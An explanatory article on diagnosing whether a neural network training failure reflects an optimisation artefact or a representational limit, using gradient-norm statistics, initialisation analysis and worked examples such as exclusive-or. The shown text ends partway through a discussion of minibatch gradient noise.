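# Using gradient-norm statistics to test whether a training failure is an optimisation artefact

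## What does it mean to call a training failure an optimisation artefact?

A training failure is an optimisation artefact if weights that do the task exist but the training procedure did not reach them. If no setting of the model's weights does the task well, the failure is instead a representational limit. The two can look the same, since in both cases the loss stops falling while it is still too high. Changing the training may fix an optimisation artefact, but a representational limit calls for a different model. To tell them apart, researchers often look at the size of the gradient, the set of derivatives used to update the weights.

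### Networks, losses and gradients

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) describes the standard form, in which the input is a list of numbers and each layer multiplies the list it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a second set of weights (the biases) and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer's output is the prediction. An architecture fixes the number of layers, their sizes and their connections, and training sets the weights. The function class of an architecture is the set of all functions it can compute across all settings of its weights.

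A loss function scores each prediction against the right answer, for example by the squared difference between them. The training loss is the average score over the training examples, and it depends only on the weights once the architecture and data are fixed.

The gradient is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to all the weights. It points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so a small enough step the other way lowers the loss. The gradient norm is the length of this vector, the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives. The per-layer gradient norm is the same quantity computed over one layer's weights. Backpropagation computes all these derivatives in one backward sweep, starting with the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output and working towards the input. At each layer, it uses the chain rule to turn the derivatives for the layer's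 output into derivatives for its weights and its input.

A gradient over the full training set is expensive, so most training estimates it from a minibatch, a small random sample of examples that changes at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then moves the weights against the estimate:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \alpha_k\, g_k,$$

where $g_k$ is the minibatch gradient at step $k$ and $\alpha_k$ is the step size, or learning rate. Most large models use a variant called Adam, which divides a running mean of each weight's gradient by the root of a running mean of its square. A weight whose gradients are small but consistent therefore still moves at a fair pace. Many training recipes add gradient clipping: whenever the gradient norm exceeds a set threshold, the program scales the whole gradient down to that threshold and leaves its direction alone.

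### Splitting the excess loss

Three values of the training loss matter for the diagnosis. $L_{\text{reached}}$ is the loss at the end of training. $L_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest loss that any setting of the weights can attain, or approach. $L_{\text{ideal}}$ is the lowest loss that any function whatsoever could attain on the same data, inside the function class or outside it. The excess loss then splits in two:

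$$L_{\text{reached}} - L_{\text{ideal}} = \underbrace{(L_{\text{best}} - L_{\text{ideal}})}_{\text{representational limit}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{reached}} - L_{\text{best}})}_{\text{optimisation artefact}}$$

This is a simplified version of a standard decomposition in learning theory. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bounds a trained network's error on new data using three terms: approximation error, which the function class imposes; statistical error, which comes from the finite sample; and optimisation error, the gap in training loss that the algorithm leaves. The statistical term drops out here because every quantity is measured on the training data.

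The exclusive-or function, for example, takes two bits and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1, so the correct answers for its four possible inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Under squared loss, $L_{\text{ideal}}$ is zero. The best linear model answers ½ every time, for a loss of 0.25. A network with two ReLU units can compute the function exactly, as $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$. But if training has made the inputs to both units negative for all four examples, both units output zero and the network also answers ½ every time.

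| Model and state | Reached loss | Best loss | Representational limit | Optimisation artefact | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, fully trained | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | zero |
| Linear model, stopped early | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | above zero |
| Two-unit ReLU network, both units dead | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | zero |

The fully trained linear model and the dead network give the same answers and have the same loss and gradient norm, but only the dead network's failure is an optimisation artefact. The linear model fails because no setting of its weights would do better. The linear model stopped early has that same limitation and is also undertrained, so better training would fix only the undertraining, which is the smaller problem.

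A positive representational limit is not necessarily a failure. The function class may miss the ideal by an amount too small to matter, so "failure" only makes sense relative to some standard of doing the task well, such as 99% accuracy.

### Other reasons for a bad result

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) opens with a researcher whose model never reaches a reasonable accuracy, and gives three possible explanations. The model may overfit its training data, the loss landscape may be too rugged for gradient descent to find the minimum, or there may be no setting of the weights that computes the function. The second explanation is an optimisation artefact and the third is a representational limit. Overfitting is a failure to generalise, so it falls outside this distinction.

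Bottou and colleagues give the extreme case of a function that stores every training answer and returns arbitrary answers for all other inputs. It has perfect training loss but is useless. Real networks can come close to this. In *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU networks to add two numbers modulo 97 (the remainder when the sum is divided by 97). The information had to pass through a narrow layer of *d* units. When *d* was 4 or 8, the networks fitted their training pairs but still failed on unseen pairs after 50,000 steps. Checking the training loss is enough to set such cases aside. If it is near the ideal, both terms of the split are near zero, and the trouble lies with the data or with which of many fitting solutions training reached.

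Too little training time is harder to classify. A run that ends early has a final loss above the best loss, so it meets the arithmetic definition of an optimisation artefact. In practice, though, people use the term for a failure that more of the same training would not soon fix. Continuing the run is the obvious check, although a loss that has been flat for a long time can still drop later. Some practitioners stop early on purpose because, as Bottou and colleagues note, doing so often gives better results on new data.

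Bugs and bad labels change the problem itself. If the same input appears twice in the data, labelled 0 once and 1 once, no function can get the average squared loss on that pair below 0.25. The contradiction raises $L_{\text{ideal}}$, so neither the model nor the optimiser causes this loss. If the labels are wrong but consistent, the network may fit them perfectly and still fail at the intended task. A bug that shuffles the labels or computes the wrong derivative can produce almost any pattern, which is a good reason to rule out bugs before arguing about architectures.

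### Why the diagnosis matters

Claims that an architecture "cannot learn" a task often conflate the two failures. For example, among recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, gated versions such as the LSTM had long outperformed plain ones, but it was unclear whether they could compute more or were merely easier to train. In *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) searched over training settings for each architecture, typically using many hundreds to several thousand training runs for a given task and model size. After this search, all the common designs stored nearly the same amount of information about a task, roughly five bits per weight. The plain networks stored slightly more than the gated ones but were far harder to train. Collins and colleagues concluded that many earlier comparisons had mostly measured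 ease of training.

Mistaking an optimisation failure for a limit on what a model can express can also make a theory look better than it is. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. On strings of eight bits, with 65,536 training examples, accuracy on the training sample ended between 49.7% and 59.1% across five random seeds, where guessing gives about 50%. Three of the formal theories they compared place parity beyond what a transformer can express, so all three count as predicting this failure correctly. Altabaa and colleagues think the barrier is optimisation, and that the theories are therefore right for the wrong reason. The small number of possible inputs supports their view,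 since there are only 256 strings of eight bits, few enough for a modest lookup table. So does a four-layer transformer, constructed by Kozachinskiy and colleagues, that computes parity at every length, though it encodes the positions of the bits differently from the model that failed.

Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* that many researchers have studied which tasks a transformer can represent, but few have studied whether training can find the solutions. A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that gradient descent will find them. For example, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a network large enough to represent the parity of any subset of its input bits, but with about 30 inputs it did no better than guessing in reasonable time.

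The diagnosis also affects decisions about redesign. The last layer of a language model turns a few thousand features into a score for each word or word-piece in a vocabulary that is often far larger. Researchers have known for years that this mismatch restricts which probability distributions the model can express, and some proposed richer output layers to loosen the restriction. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) tested the mismatch on a toy language in which every sequence is one symbol repeated over and over. In principle, two features are enough to bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero for any vocabulary size. Their transformer had 576 features and learned the language when the vocabulary was small. At 131,072 symbols, it did not converge properly at any learning rate they tried, even though each symbol appeared about 300 times on average.

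Good weights existed, which rules out a representational limit here: a richer output layer would have enlarged a function class that already contained the solution. Godey and Artzi make the further claim that the failure came from the last layer compressing the gradient as it passes back to the rest of the network. Because training was fixed at 41 million tokens, the existence of good weights doesn't show how much of the failure was due to slow learning.

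### Only the reached loss is visible

Training gives $L_{\text{reached}}$ directly, and $L_{\text{ideal}}$ is easy to work out for simple tasks. But $L_{\text{best}}$ is the minimum of a highly irregular function of perhaps billions of weights, and Bottou and colleagues describe the problem of finding it as intractable. The split therefore almost always has to be inferred. One successful run, or one set of hand-picked weights that solves the task, is enough to rule out a representational limit, but establishing one takes a proof, however many runs have failed.

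Researchers can sometimes prove which tasks a network can represent. In their main experiment, Kam and colleagues used a network in which each hidden unit raises its input to a fixed power *k*, an unusual choice that let them work out the function class exactly. For most of their tasks, which had the form "compute *ma* + *nb* modulo 97", suitable weights exist only if *m* + *n* = *k*, regardless of the network's width. Of their 585 training runs, all 510 on tasks outside the function class failed, and 74 of the 75 on tasks inside it succeeded. Kam and colleagues called the remaining failure an optimisation artefact, and when they trained that case again with 8,000 steps and gradient clipping, the training loss went to zero for every seed. The label was correct, but because the rerun changed both the training length and the clipping, it doesn't show whether the original run needed more time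 or was disrupted by oversized gradients.

Their narrow-layer experiment shows how easily the inference goes wrong without a proof. With *d* at 1 or 2, accuracy stayed at chance even on the training pairs, and Kam and colleagues took this to mean that the network had too little capacity to fit them. Yet a single unit is enough, provided the layers have the usual biases. Let that unit carry the plain sum *s* = *a* + *b*, which lies between 0 and 192. Three ReLU units can then produce the remainder

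$$r = \text{ReLU}(s) - 97\,\text{ReLU}(s-96) + 97\,\text{ReLU}(s-97),$$

and if the output layer gives each candidate answer *c* the score $2cr - c^2$, the highest score falls on *c* = *r*. The weights existed and training did not find them. Flat accuracy at chance, which in the main experiment went with a proven limit, here went with an optimisation artefact.

Gradient norms provide evidence about a run that the loss curve does not contain. In *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026), 18 of 192 runs of plain convolutional networks (a design for images) ended with a poor loss and high-rank internal representations, which might be mistaken for a sign that the networks were using their capacity. All 18 were 32-layer networks with sine-wave activations trained with SGD, and the gradient norm in every layer was zero to six decimal places. These networks had never trained, so their losses don't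 show what the architecture can represent. The zeros alone would not have justified that conclusion, because the fully trained linear model in the exclusive-or example also has a gradient norm of zero, and it has reached the best loss it can.

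## How do gradients vanish or explode, and which statistics show it?

Backpropagation finds the gradient for an early layer by multiplying one matrix for each layer above it. The gradient vanishes if these matrices mostly shrink the vectors they multiply, and explodes if they mostly stretch them. Vanishing gradients barely change the early layers' weights during training, while exploding gradients can move weights far from their previous values. Both can cause an optimisation artefact, and both are visible in the gradient norms.

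### A product of Jacobians

Number the layers from 1 at the input to $d$ at the output, and write $C$ for the loss on one training example. Layer $i$ turns the list $h_{i-1}$ into its activations $h_i = \varphi(s_i)$, where $s_i = W_i h_{i-1} + b_i$ and $\varphi$ is the nonlinear function. The layer's Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs:

$$J_i = \text{diag}(\varphi'(s_i))\, W_i,$$

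where the diagonal matrix holds the slope of $\varphi$ at each unit. The chain rule then gives the derivative of the loss with respect to the output of layer $i$, known as the back-propagated gradient:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial h_i} = J_{i+1}^{\top} J_{i+2}^{\top} \cdots J_d^{\top}\, \frac{\partial C}{\partial h_d}.$$

Even small changes in the gradient's length compound across layers. If every Jacobian multiplies the length by 0.9, only about 0.00003 of it remains after 100 layers. If the factor is 1.1, the length grows about 14,000-fold. Real Jacobians stretch some directions and shrink others, so a gradient can explode along a few directions while it vanishes along the rest.

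The gradient for a layer's weights also depends on the layer's input, because each weight multiplies one of the incoming activations:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial W_i} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}\, h_{i-1}^{\top}, \qquad \left\|\frac{\partial C}{\partial W_i}\right\| = \left\|\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}\right\| \, \|h_{i-1}\|.$$

A layer's weight gradient can be small because either the backpropagated derivatives or the layer's input activations are small. The bias gradient is just $\partial C/\partial s_i$, without the activation factor.

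### One matrix applied many times

A recurrent network uses the same weights at every time step, so over 100 steps it acts like a 100-layer network whose layers share one weight matrix. Researchers first encountered the problem in recurrent networks. Hochreiter's German diploma thesis, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen* (1991), analysed how the error signal fades as it travels back in time.

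In a linear recurrent network with matrix $W$, the product over $k$ steps is $W^k$, and the largest absolute eigenvalue of $W$ determines whether it shrinks or can grow as $k$ increases. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) showed in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* that the long-range gradient must vanish if this value is below 1, and can explode only if it is above 1. For nonlinear units whose slope never exceeds $\gamma$, they put the threshold at $1/\gamma$, which is 1 for tanh and 4 for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with outputs between 0 and 1.

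The nonlinear version needs a correction because its proof bounds the largest singular value of $W$, the most by which $W$ can stretch any vector, and small eigenvalues do not guarantee a small singular value. For example, the matrix with rows (2, −4) and (1, −2) has only zero eigenvalues, and its square is the zero matrix. But if the second unit is on a flat part of tanh while the first stays near zero, the Jacobian has rows (2, 0) and (1, 0), and the gradient doubles at every step.

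Because the time steps share their weights, the gradient for those weights is a sum of contributions from every earlier step. Vanishing removes only the distant contributions, so the total norm can look ordinary while the network learns nothing about events more than a few steps back. Hochreiter points out in a later article, *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, that raising the learning rate does not help because it enlarges the near and distant contributions alike. In one of the article's tasks, a network had to remember the first symbol of a sequence and reproduce it at the end. With a delay of four steps, a standard gradient method succeeded in 78% of trials at a learning rate of 1, but in only 22% at a learning rate of 10. With a delay of ten steps, it never succeeded, even after five million training sequences.

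That failure could in principle have been a representational limit. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, ruled this out for a simpler task. They used a single tanh neuron that feeds its output back to itself through a weight $w$. When $w$ is above 1, the neuron has two stable states, one positive and one negative, so it can store one bit indefinitely. Training had to adjust the first three inputs to push the neuron into the correct state. The remaining inputs were random noise. As the sequences grew longer, training became very unlikely to succeed, even when $w$ started at 1.25, where both stable states already exist, so gradient descent was failing to find good weights that existed. Bengio and colleagues also proved that holding a bit securely against noise makes the long-range derivatives shrink, so in this case the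 vanishing comes partly from the task.

### Saturated and dead units

The slopes in the Jacobian can shrink the gradient even when the weights are a sensible size. The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, reached when its input is zero, and is below 0.007 at an input of 5. Ten layers of sigmoids therefore multiply the gradient by at most 0.25¹⁰, about one millionth, unless the weights compensate. Hochreiter showed that larger weights are a poor remedy because they saturate the units, pushing them further onto the flat parts of the curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows.

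Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, observed saturation during training. In a sigmoid network with four hidden layers, the activations of the top hidden layer soon fell to nearly zero, where the sigmoid is almost flat. They began to recover only around epoch 100 (an epoch is usually one pass through the training data). With five hidden layers, the network never recovered during the run. Glorot and Bengio suggest that the output layer first learns to rely on its biases because the random features below it are useless, so training pushes those features towards zero. This does no harm with tanh, which is steepest at zero.

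ReLU has a slope of exactly 1 for positive inputs, so active units do not shrink the gradient. For negative inputs, both its output and its slope are zero. Zeros on some inputs are normal, and Glorot et al. found in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* that networks with many true zeros trained well on large labelled datasets without a separate pre-training stage. A unit is dead when its input is negative on every training example, which can happen if one oversized step makes its bias very negative. A dead unit's own weights get no gradient, it passes none back, and the weights applied to its output get none either.

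A single dead unit may become active again if other units pass enough gradient to the layers below to change its inputs. If every unit in a layer is dead, the gradient is exactly zero for that layer and everything below it, and the network outputs the same value for every input. The two-unit network that output ½ for every exclusive-or input was in this state.

### Choosing the initial weights

If the factors start close to 1, training at least begins with a usable gradient. Consider a layer with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs, whose weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $v$. Each of its sums adds up $n_{\text{in}}$ products of a weight and an activation, so with biases at zero

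$$\text{Var}[s] = n_{\text{in}}\, v\, \mathbb{E}[h^2].$$

Near zero, tanh is almost the identity, so its output has about the same variance as its input. The activations then keep their size from layer to layer if $n_{\text{in}} v = 1$. On the way back, each derivative adds up $n_{\text{out}}$ products instead, so the back-propagated gradient keeps its size if $n_{\text{out}} v = 1$. Both conditions can hold only when the layer has as many inputs as outputs. Glorot and Bengio proposed the compromise

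$$v = \frac{2}{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}},$$

now often called Xavier initialisation. The usual recipe at the time drew weights uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}$ and $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}$, which has variance $1/(3n_{\text{in}})$. In layers of equal width, this cuts the variance of the signal to a third at every layer, so after ten layers the signal has about 0.4% of its original length.

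ReLU needs a different constant because it sets the negative half of a symmetric distribution to zero. This halves the mean square, so the weights need twice the variance to compensate. Nguyen (2021), in *A Fully Rigorous Proof of the Derivation of Xavier and He's Initialization*, gives the variance as $2/n_{\text{in}}$ to preserve the forward signal or $2/n_{\text{out}}$ to preserve the backward signal.

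This factor of two matters a lot in deep networks. *On weight initialization in deep neural networks* (2017) calculates that the variance in a ReLU network with Xavier initialisation falls to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ by layer 22 and 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ by layer 30. This fits an earlier experiment in which a 22-layer network trained with that initialisation but a 30-layer network did not. Depth itself is not the obstacle, since Xiao and colleagues trained networks of 10,000 layers in 2018 using only carefully chosen initial weights, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

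These calculations hold only at initialisation. Training makes the weights depend on the activations, and the factors can then drift away from 1.

### What to log

Several statistics help to locate the problem. Each usually comes from a single minibatch, so it contains sampling noise.

The global gradient norm combines all the layers. If $g_i$ is the gradient for the weights of layer $i$, then

$$\|g\| = \sqrt{\|g_1\|^2 + \|g_2\|^2 + \cdots + \|g_d\|^2}.$$

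The total gradient norm is the square root of the sum of the squared layer norms, so the layers with the largest norms dominate it. If one layer has a norm of 1 and another has 0.001, the total is 1.0000005, and it would barely change if the smaller norm fell to zero. The per-layer norms therefore need separate curves on a logarithmic scale. A layer with 100 times as many weights will have ten times the norm even if its typical derivative is the same, so dividing each norm by the square root of the number of weights makes layers of different sizes easier to compare.

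The norm of the gradient that the network produces has to be measured before clipping, because the optimiser receives a gradient whose norm never exceeds the clipping threshold. In a log of clipped norms, an explosion therefore appears as a flat line. Clipping by global norm doesn't change the ratios between the layers' gradient norms.

The ratio of update size to weight size, $\|\Delta W_i\| / \|W_i\|$, measures how far a layer moves at each step relative to its size. For example, a layer of 10,000 weights with a typical size of 0.1 has a weight norm of 10. If its gradient norm is 0.0001, SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the layer by one millionth of its size per step, so a 1% change takes at least 10,000 steps. Adam divides out the scale of the gradient. At a learning rate of 0.001, it moves each weight by about 0.001 per step if the gradients are consistent, which changes the layer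 by about 1% in a single step. A layer with this gradient norm can therefore be nearly frozen under SGD but change quickly under Adam.

It also helps to log the back-propagated gradient itself, or the bias gradients, which are the same derivatives averaged over the minibatch, because weight-gradient norms can be similar across layers even when gradients vanish. In Glorot and Bengio's study, the back-propagated gradients under the old initialisation shrank on their way to the input, but the weight gradients were about equal in every layer. A layer's weight gradient is the product of its input activations and the back-propagated derivatives, and the larger activations in early layers offset the smaller derivatives there. As training went on, the weight gradients became larger in the lower layers than in the upper ones, so a profile taken at the first step may not describe the rest of the run.

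### Reading the profile across depth

The mechanisms described so far leave different profiles:

| Mechanism | Back-propagated gradient, from output to input | Weight gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Small slopes, activations keep their size (deep sigmoid networks) | shrinks steadily | shrink towards the input |
| Small initial weights, activations shrink too | shrinks steadily | small, about equal in every layer |
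| Large factors, activations keep their size | grows steadily | grow towards the input |
| A whole layer of dead ReLU units | zero below the dead layer | zero in that layer and below, and for the weights that read its output |
| Vanishing through time in a recurrent network | shrinks with distance in time | total often ordinary, distant contributions missing |

The pattern of gradient norms across layers matters more than any single value, partly because a layer's norm also depends on the scale of its weights. A steady slope on a logarithmic plot of norm against depth suggests that the gradient is multiplied by a similar factor at each layer. A sudden drop to exactly zero suggests that one layer is blocking the gradient.

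Google's Deep Learning Tuning Playbook focuses on the global gradient norm over time. It recommends logging the norm before clipping, then plotting both the norm at each step and a histogram of the norms over all steps. Large norms at the start suggest early instability, and sudden peaks suggest instability in the middle of training. The Playbook suggests starting with a clipping threshold at about the 90th percentile of the norms. If clipping affects more than half of the updates, it advises lowering the learning rate instead, since clipping that often has the same effect. Infrequent evaluation can miss cases where a network is unstable for only a few steps and then trains slowly, so the Playbook suggests a run of about 500 steps at twice the best learning rate, with an evaluation at every step.

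This advice works well for exploding gradients, which dominate the global norm, but less well for vanishing gradients, because early layers can lose their gradient without changing that norm much.

### Confirming the mechanism with a repair

A suspicious gradient-norm profile is only evidence of a correlation until someone fixes the supposed cause. If the diagnosis is right, the fix should return the norms to a normal range and make the network learn. If the norms recover but the network still does not learn, small gradients were not the main obstacle, or not the only one.

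A repair gives the clearest evidence of an optimisation artefact when it leaves the function class unchanged. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reports that a 30-layer ReLU network with Xavier initialisation stalled completely, with diminishing gradients. The same network trained once the initialisation was corrected for ReLU. The architecture had not changed, so the stall was an optimisation artefact. However, the repaired network had a 38.6% error rate on ImageNet, against 33.8% for a 14-layer network, so the repair did not make the extra depth useful.

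In a less extreme example, Glorot and Bengio's initialisation kept the gradients about equal across the layers of a five-layer tanh network trained on images of simple shapes, and cut the test error from 27% to 16%.

Pascanu and colleagues distinguished the effects of exploding and vanishing gradients by addressing first one and then the other. Their network read a long sequence of symbols and had to output the order of two important ones. Clipping the gradients raised the success rate on short sequences, but SGD failed beyond 20 steps with or without it. They then added a penalty that discouraged the back-propagated gradient from changing length between time steps. With both clipping and the penalty, training succeeded every time on sequences of up to 200 steps. The network was the same throughout, so it could represent the task even when training failed.

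Residual connections are a more powerful repair, but they change the architecture. A residual layer adds its input to its output, $h_i = h_{i-1} + F(h_{i-1})$, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of $F$. The identity term passes the gradient back unchanged. In the 4,084 small regression networks of *Representations Have Trajectories*, residual networks had about 5.5 times the odds of reaching a very low training loss, after adjustment for depth, optimiser and other settings. A success with residual connections shows that good weights exist for the new architecture, but doesn't show that they existed for the old one. The same caution applies to normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a fixed spread to stop them from shrinking or growing with depth.

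Hyper-connections replace the single residual route with several parallel ones and mix them at every layer using a learned matrix. *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) explains that the product of these unconstrained matrices across layers can explode or vanish, which undoes the benefit of the residual route. *mHC* (2025) found that the product could amplify a signal by a factor of up to nearly 3,000. Requiring each mixing matrix to have non-negative entries, with every row and column summing to 1 or very nearly 1, reduced that maximum to about 1.6. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) notes that this constraint also steadied the training loss and gradient norm in a model with 27 billion parameters.

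The repair may have a drawback, though. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) also found that the constraint removed the gradient spikes, but the mixing matrices had collapsed towards the identity. The constraint therefore stabilised the gradient norms but largely stopped the exchange of information between parallel routes that hyper-connections were meant to add.

### Two diagnoses from 2026

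*Representations Have Trajectories* reports 18 sine-wave networks whose logged gradients were zero in every layer. None of them had such a repair. They came from a grid of 192 runs, each lasting 300 epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The grid varied depth (8 or 32 layers), activation function, width, optimiser, initialisation and amount of data. The 18 networks made up three quarters of the 24 runs that combined 32 layers, sine activations (known as SIREN) and SGD. Their average training loss was 2.66, worse than the 2.30 that a network would get by giving every class the same probability.

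The high loss supports the conclusion that these networks had not trained, but vanishing through depth does not explain the zeros. The gradient for layer 32 passes through hardly any layers, so repeated shrinking should leave it at an ordinary size and bring only the gradients of much earlier layers close to zero. The activation was $\sin(30x)$, whose slope can be as large as 30, so it is more likely to enlarge a gradient than to shrink it. A numerical overflow or a logging fault might produce a full row of zeros. Logging more decimal places and rerunning the same networks with a lower sine frequency would help distinguish these explanations.

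In *When Adaptation Fails*, Fang, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They kept CLIP's weights fixed and trained a small set of additional input vectors, called prompts, on 16 labelled images per class. They also trained gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that scale the prompts and were meant to adjust how many the model used. The gates hardly moved from their starting values. On ImageNet, averaged over three random seeds, the gradient norm was 0.511 for the prompts and 0.0016 for the gates, about 320 times smaller. The global norm would not have shown this difference, because the gates contributed less than 0.001% of it.

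Fang and colleagues then gave the gates a learning rate 50 times larger. They concluded that the problem was more than step size, because the gate gradient was still about 200 times smaller than the prompt gradient. Comparing the norms does not establish this, since a learning rate multiplies the gradient only after backpropagation has computed it. The higher rate directly changes the update, and with SGD it reduced the gap in update size from about 320-fold to about 4-fold. The better evidence is that the gates still did not adapt. They also did not adapt with AdamW (a variant of Adam), with different initial values, or with a correction that cancelled the small slope of the sigmoid inside each gate.

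Fang and colleagues attribute the failure to structural weakening of the gradient, and point to that slope. But the slope accounts for little of the gap. If a gate with parameter $g$ multiplies a prompt vector $p$ by the sigmoid $\sigma(g)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{|\partial C/\partial g|}{\|\partial C/\partial p\|} = (1-\sigma(g))\,\|p\|\,|\cos\theta|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the prompt and the derivative of the loss with respect to the scaled prompt. The gates started at $g = 1$, where $1-\sigma(g)$ is 0.27. That explains a factor of about four. The rest has to come from short prompt vectors, or from a loss that depends very little on their length.

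A simpler possibility is that the gates had nothing useful to learn. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015), a set of lecture notes, explains that a derivative near zero in a recurrent network may mean either that the weights are badly set or that the true function does not contain the dependency. In the main CLIP experiment, each of these gates multiplied its prompt by the same number for every image, so training could get the same result by rescaling the prompt. Leaving all the gates fully on gave the same accuracy as training them, to two decimal places, on all three datasets. Random gates did worse, by 5.6 percentage points on the satellite images of EuroSAT, so the settings had some effect, but no setting beat leaving the gates fully on.

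The small gradients therefore show that these gates did not train, but not that training missed a better solution. The case is less clear for another design that Fang and colleagues tested, in which the gates depended on the image and so could do something a fixed prompt could not. Their gradient norm was only 0.000007, and ImageNet accuracy was 72.98% with the gates and 73.02% without them. Calling this result an optimisation artefact would require finding gate settings that do better.

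## What does the gradient norm say when the loss stops falling?

The tiny gradients in Fang and colleagues' gates could not show whether training had missed a better solution, and tiny gradients across a whole network whose loss has stopped falling can't show this either. Large gradients are more informative. In the chapter *Optimization for Training Deep Models* of their 2016 textbook *Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville recommend plotting the gradient norm over time. If the norm does not shrink to an insignificant size, the run has not stalled at a local minimum or any other critical point (a setting of the weights where the full gradient is zero).

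They suggest the test because many practitioners blame local minima for almost every difficulty in training. The gradient is zero at every critical point, so a clearly non-zero gradient rules out local minima and all other critical points. A small gradient rules out very little, because saddle points, wide flat regions and gentle slopes all have small gradients, and so do the best parameters of a model that cannot do the task.

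A non-zero full gradient also proves that part of the excess loss is an optimisation artefact, because a small enough step against the gradient would lower the loss. But that part may be tiny. If the curvature never exceeds $S$, a gradient step of size $1/S$ lowers the loss by at least $\|g\|^2/(2S)$. With a gradient norm of 0.5 and a curvature bound of 1,000, the guaranteed improvement is only 0.000125. A large gradient also doesn't rule out a representational limit, since the linear model that stopped early on exclusive-or had both problems.

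### Same norm, opposite diagnoses

In the exclusive-or example, the fully trained linear model and the dead ReLU network both had a full gradient of zero, although only the dead network's failure was an optimisation artefact. The gradients for single examples show how these zeros arise. Both models always output ½, so their errors (output minus target) are the same. On each example, the gradient is twice the error times the derivative of the output with respect to each weight:

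| Input | Target | Error | Linear model: gradient for $(w_1, w_2, b)$ | Dead network: gradient for the output bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | ½ | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −½ | (0, −1, −1) | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | −½ | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | ½ | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| Average | | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The gradients for single examples are far from zero. Their norms lie between 1 and 1.73 in the linear model and are exactly 1 in the dead network, where only the output bias has a nonzero gradient. They cancel when averaged because two examples push the output down and two push it up.

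By looking at the gradient from each example separately, we can find dead units, whose weights get no gradient from any example, but not every bad critical point. Suppose both hidden units compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+1)$, and the output layer subtracts one from the other and adds ½. Both units are active on all four inputs, and the single-example gradients are non-zero in both layers but average to zero. Small changes to the weights leave both units active, so the network stays linear on these inputs and its loss cannot fall below 0.25. This is therefore a local minimum, even though the network can solve the task, and its gradients cancel just as they do in the linear model.

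### How minibatch noise hides a zero gradient

Most logs record the norm of a minibatch gradient, which can be large even at an exact critical point. A program that measured the gradient on one exclusive-or example at a time would log norms of at least 1 for both models.

The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Write $G$ for the full gradient and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients. The sum of its diagonal entries, $\text{tr}(\Sigma)$, is the total variance: the average squared distance between a single-example gradient and $G$. A minibatch gradient $g_B$ is the average of $B$ examples drawn at random, so it equals $G$ plus noise that averages to zero. When the sum is squared, the cross term between $G$ and the noise also averages to zero. Averaging $B$ independent draws divides the variance by $B$, which gives

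$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_B\|^2 = \|G\|^2 + \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}{B}.$$

For example, suppose the full gradient has a norm of 0.1, the total variance is 100 and the batch size is 100. The expected squared norm is 0.01 + 1 = 1.01, so the logged norm is about 1, and noise makes up 99% of the squared norm. If the full gradient then fell to zero, the logged norm would drop by only about half a percent.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, study the ratio of the two parts, which they call the gradient noise scale. In its simple form it is

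$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{simple}} = \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}{\|G\|^2}.$$

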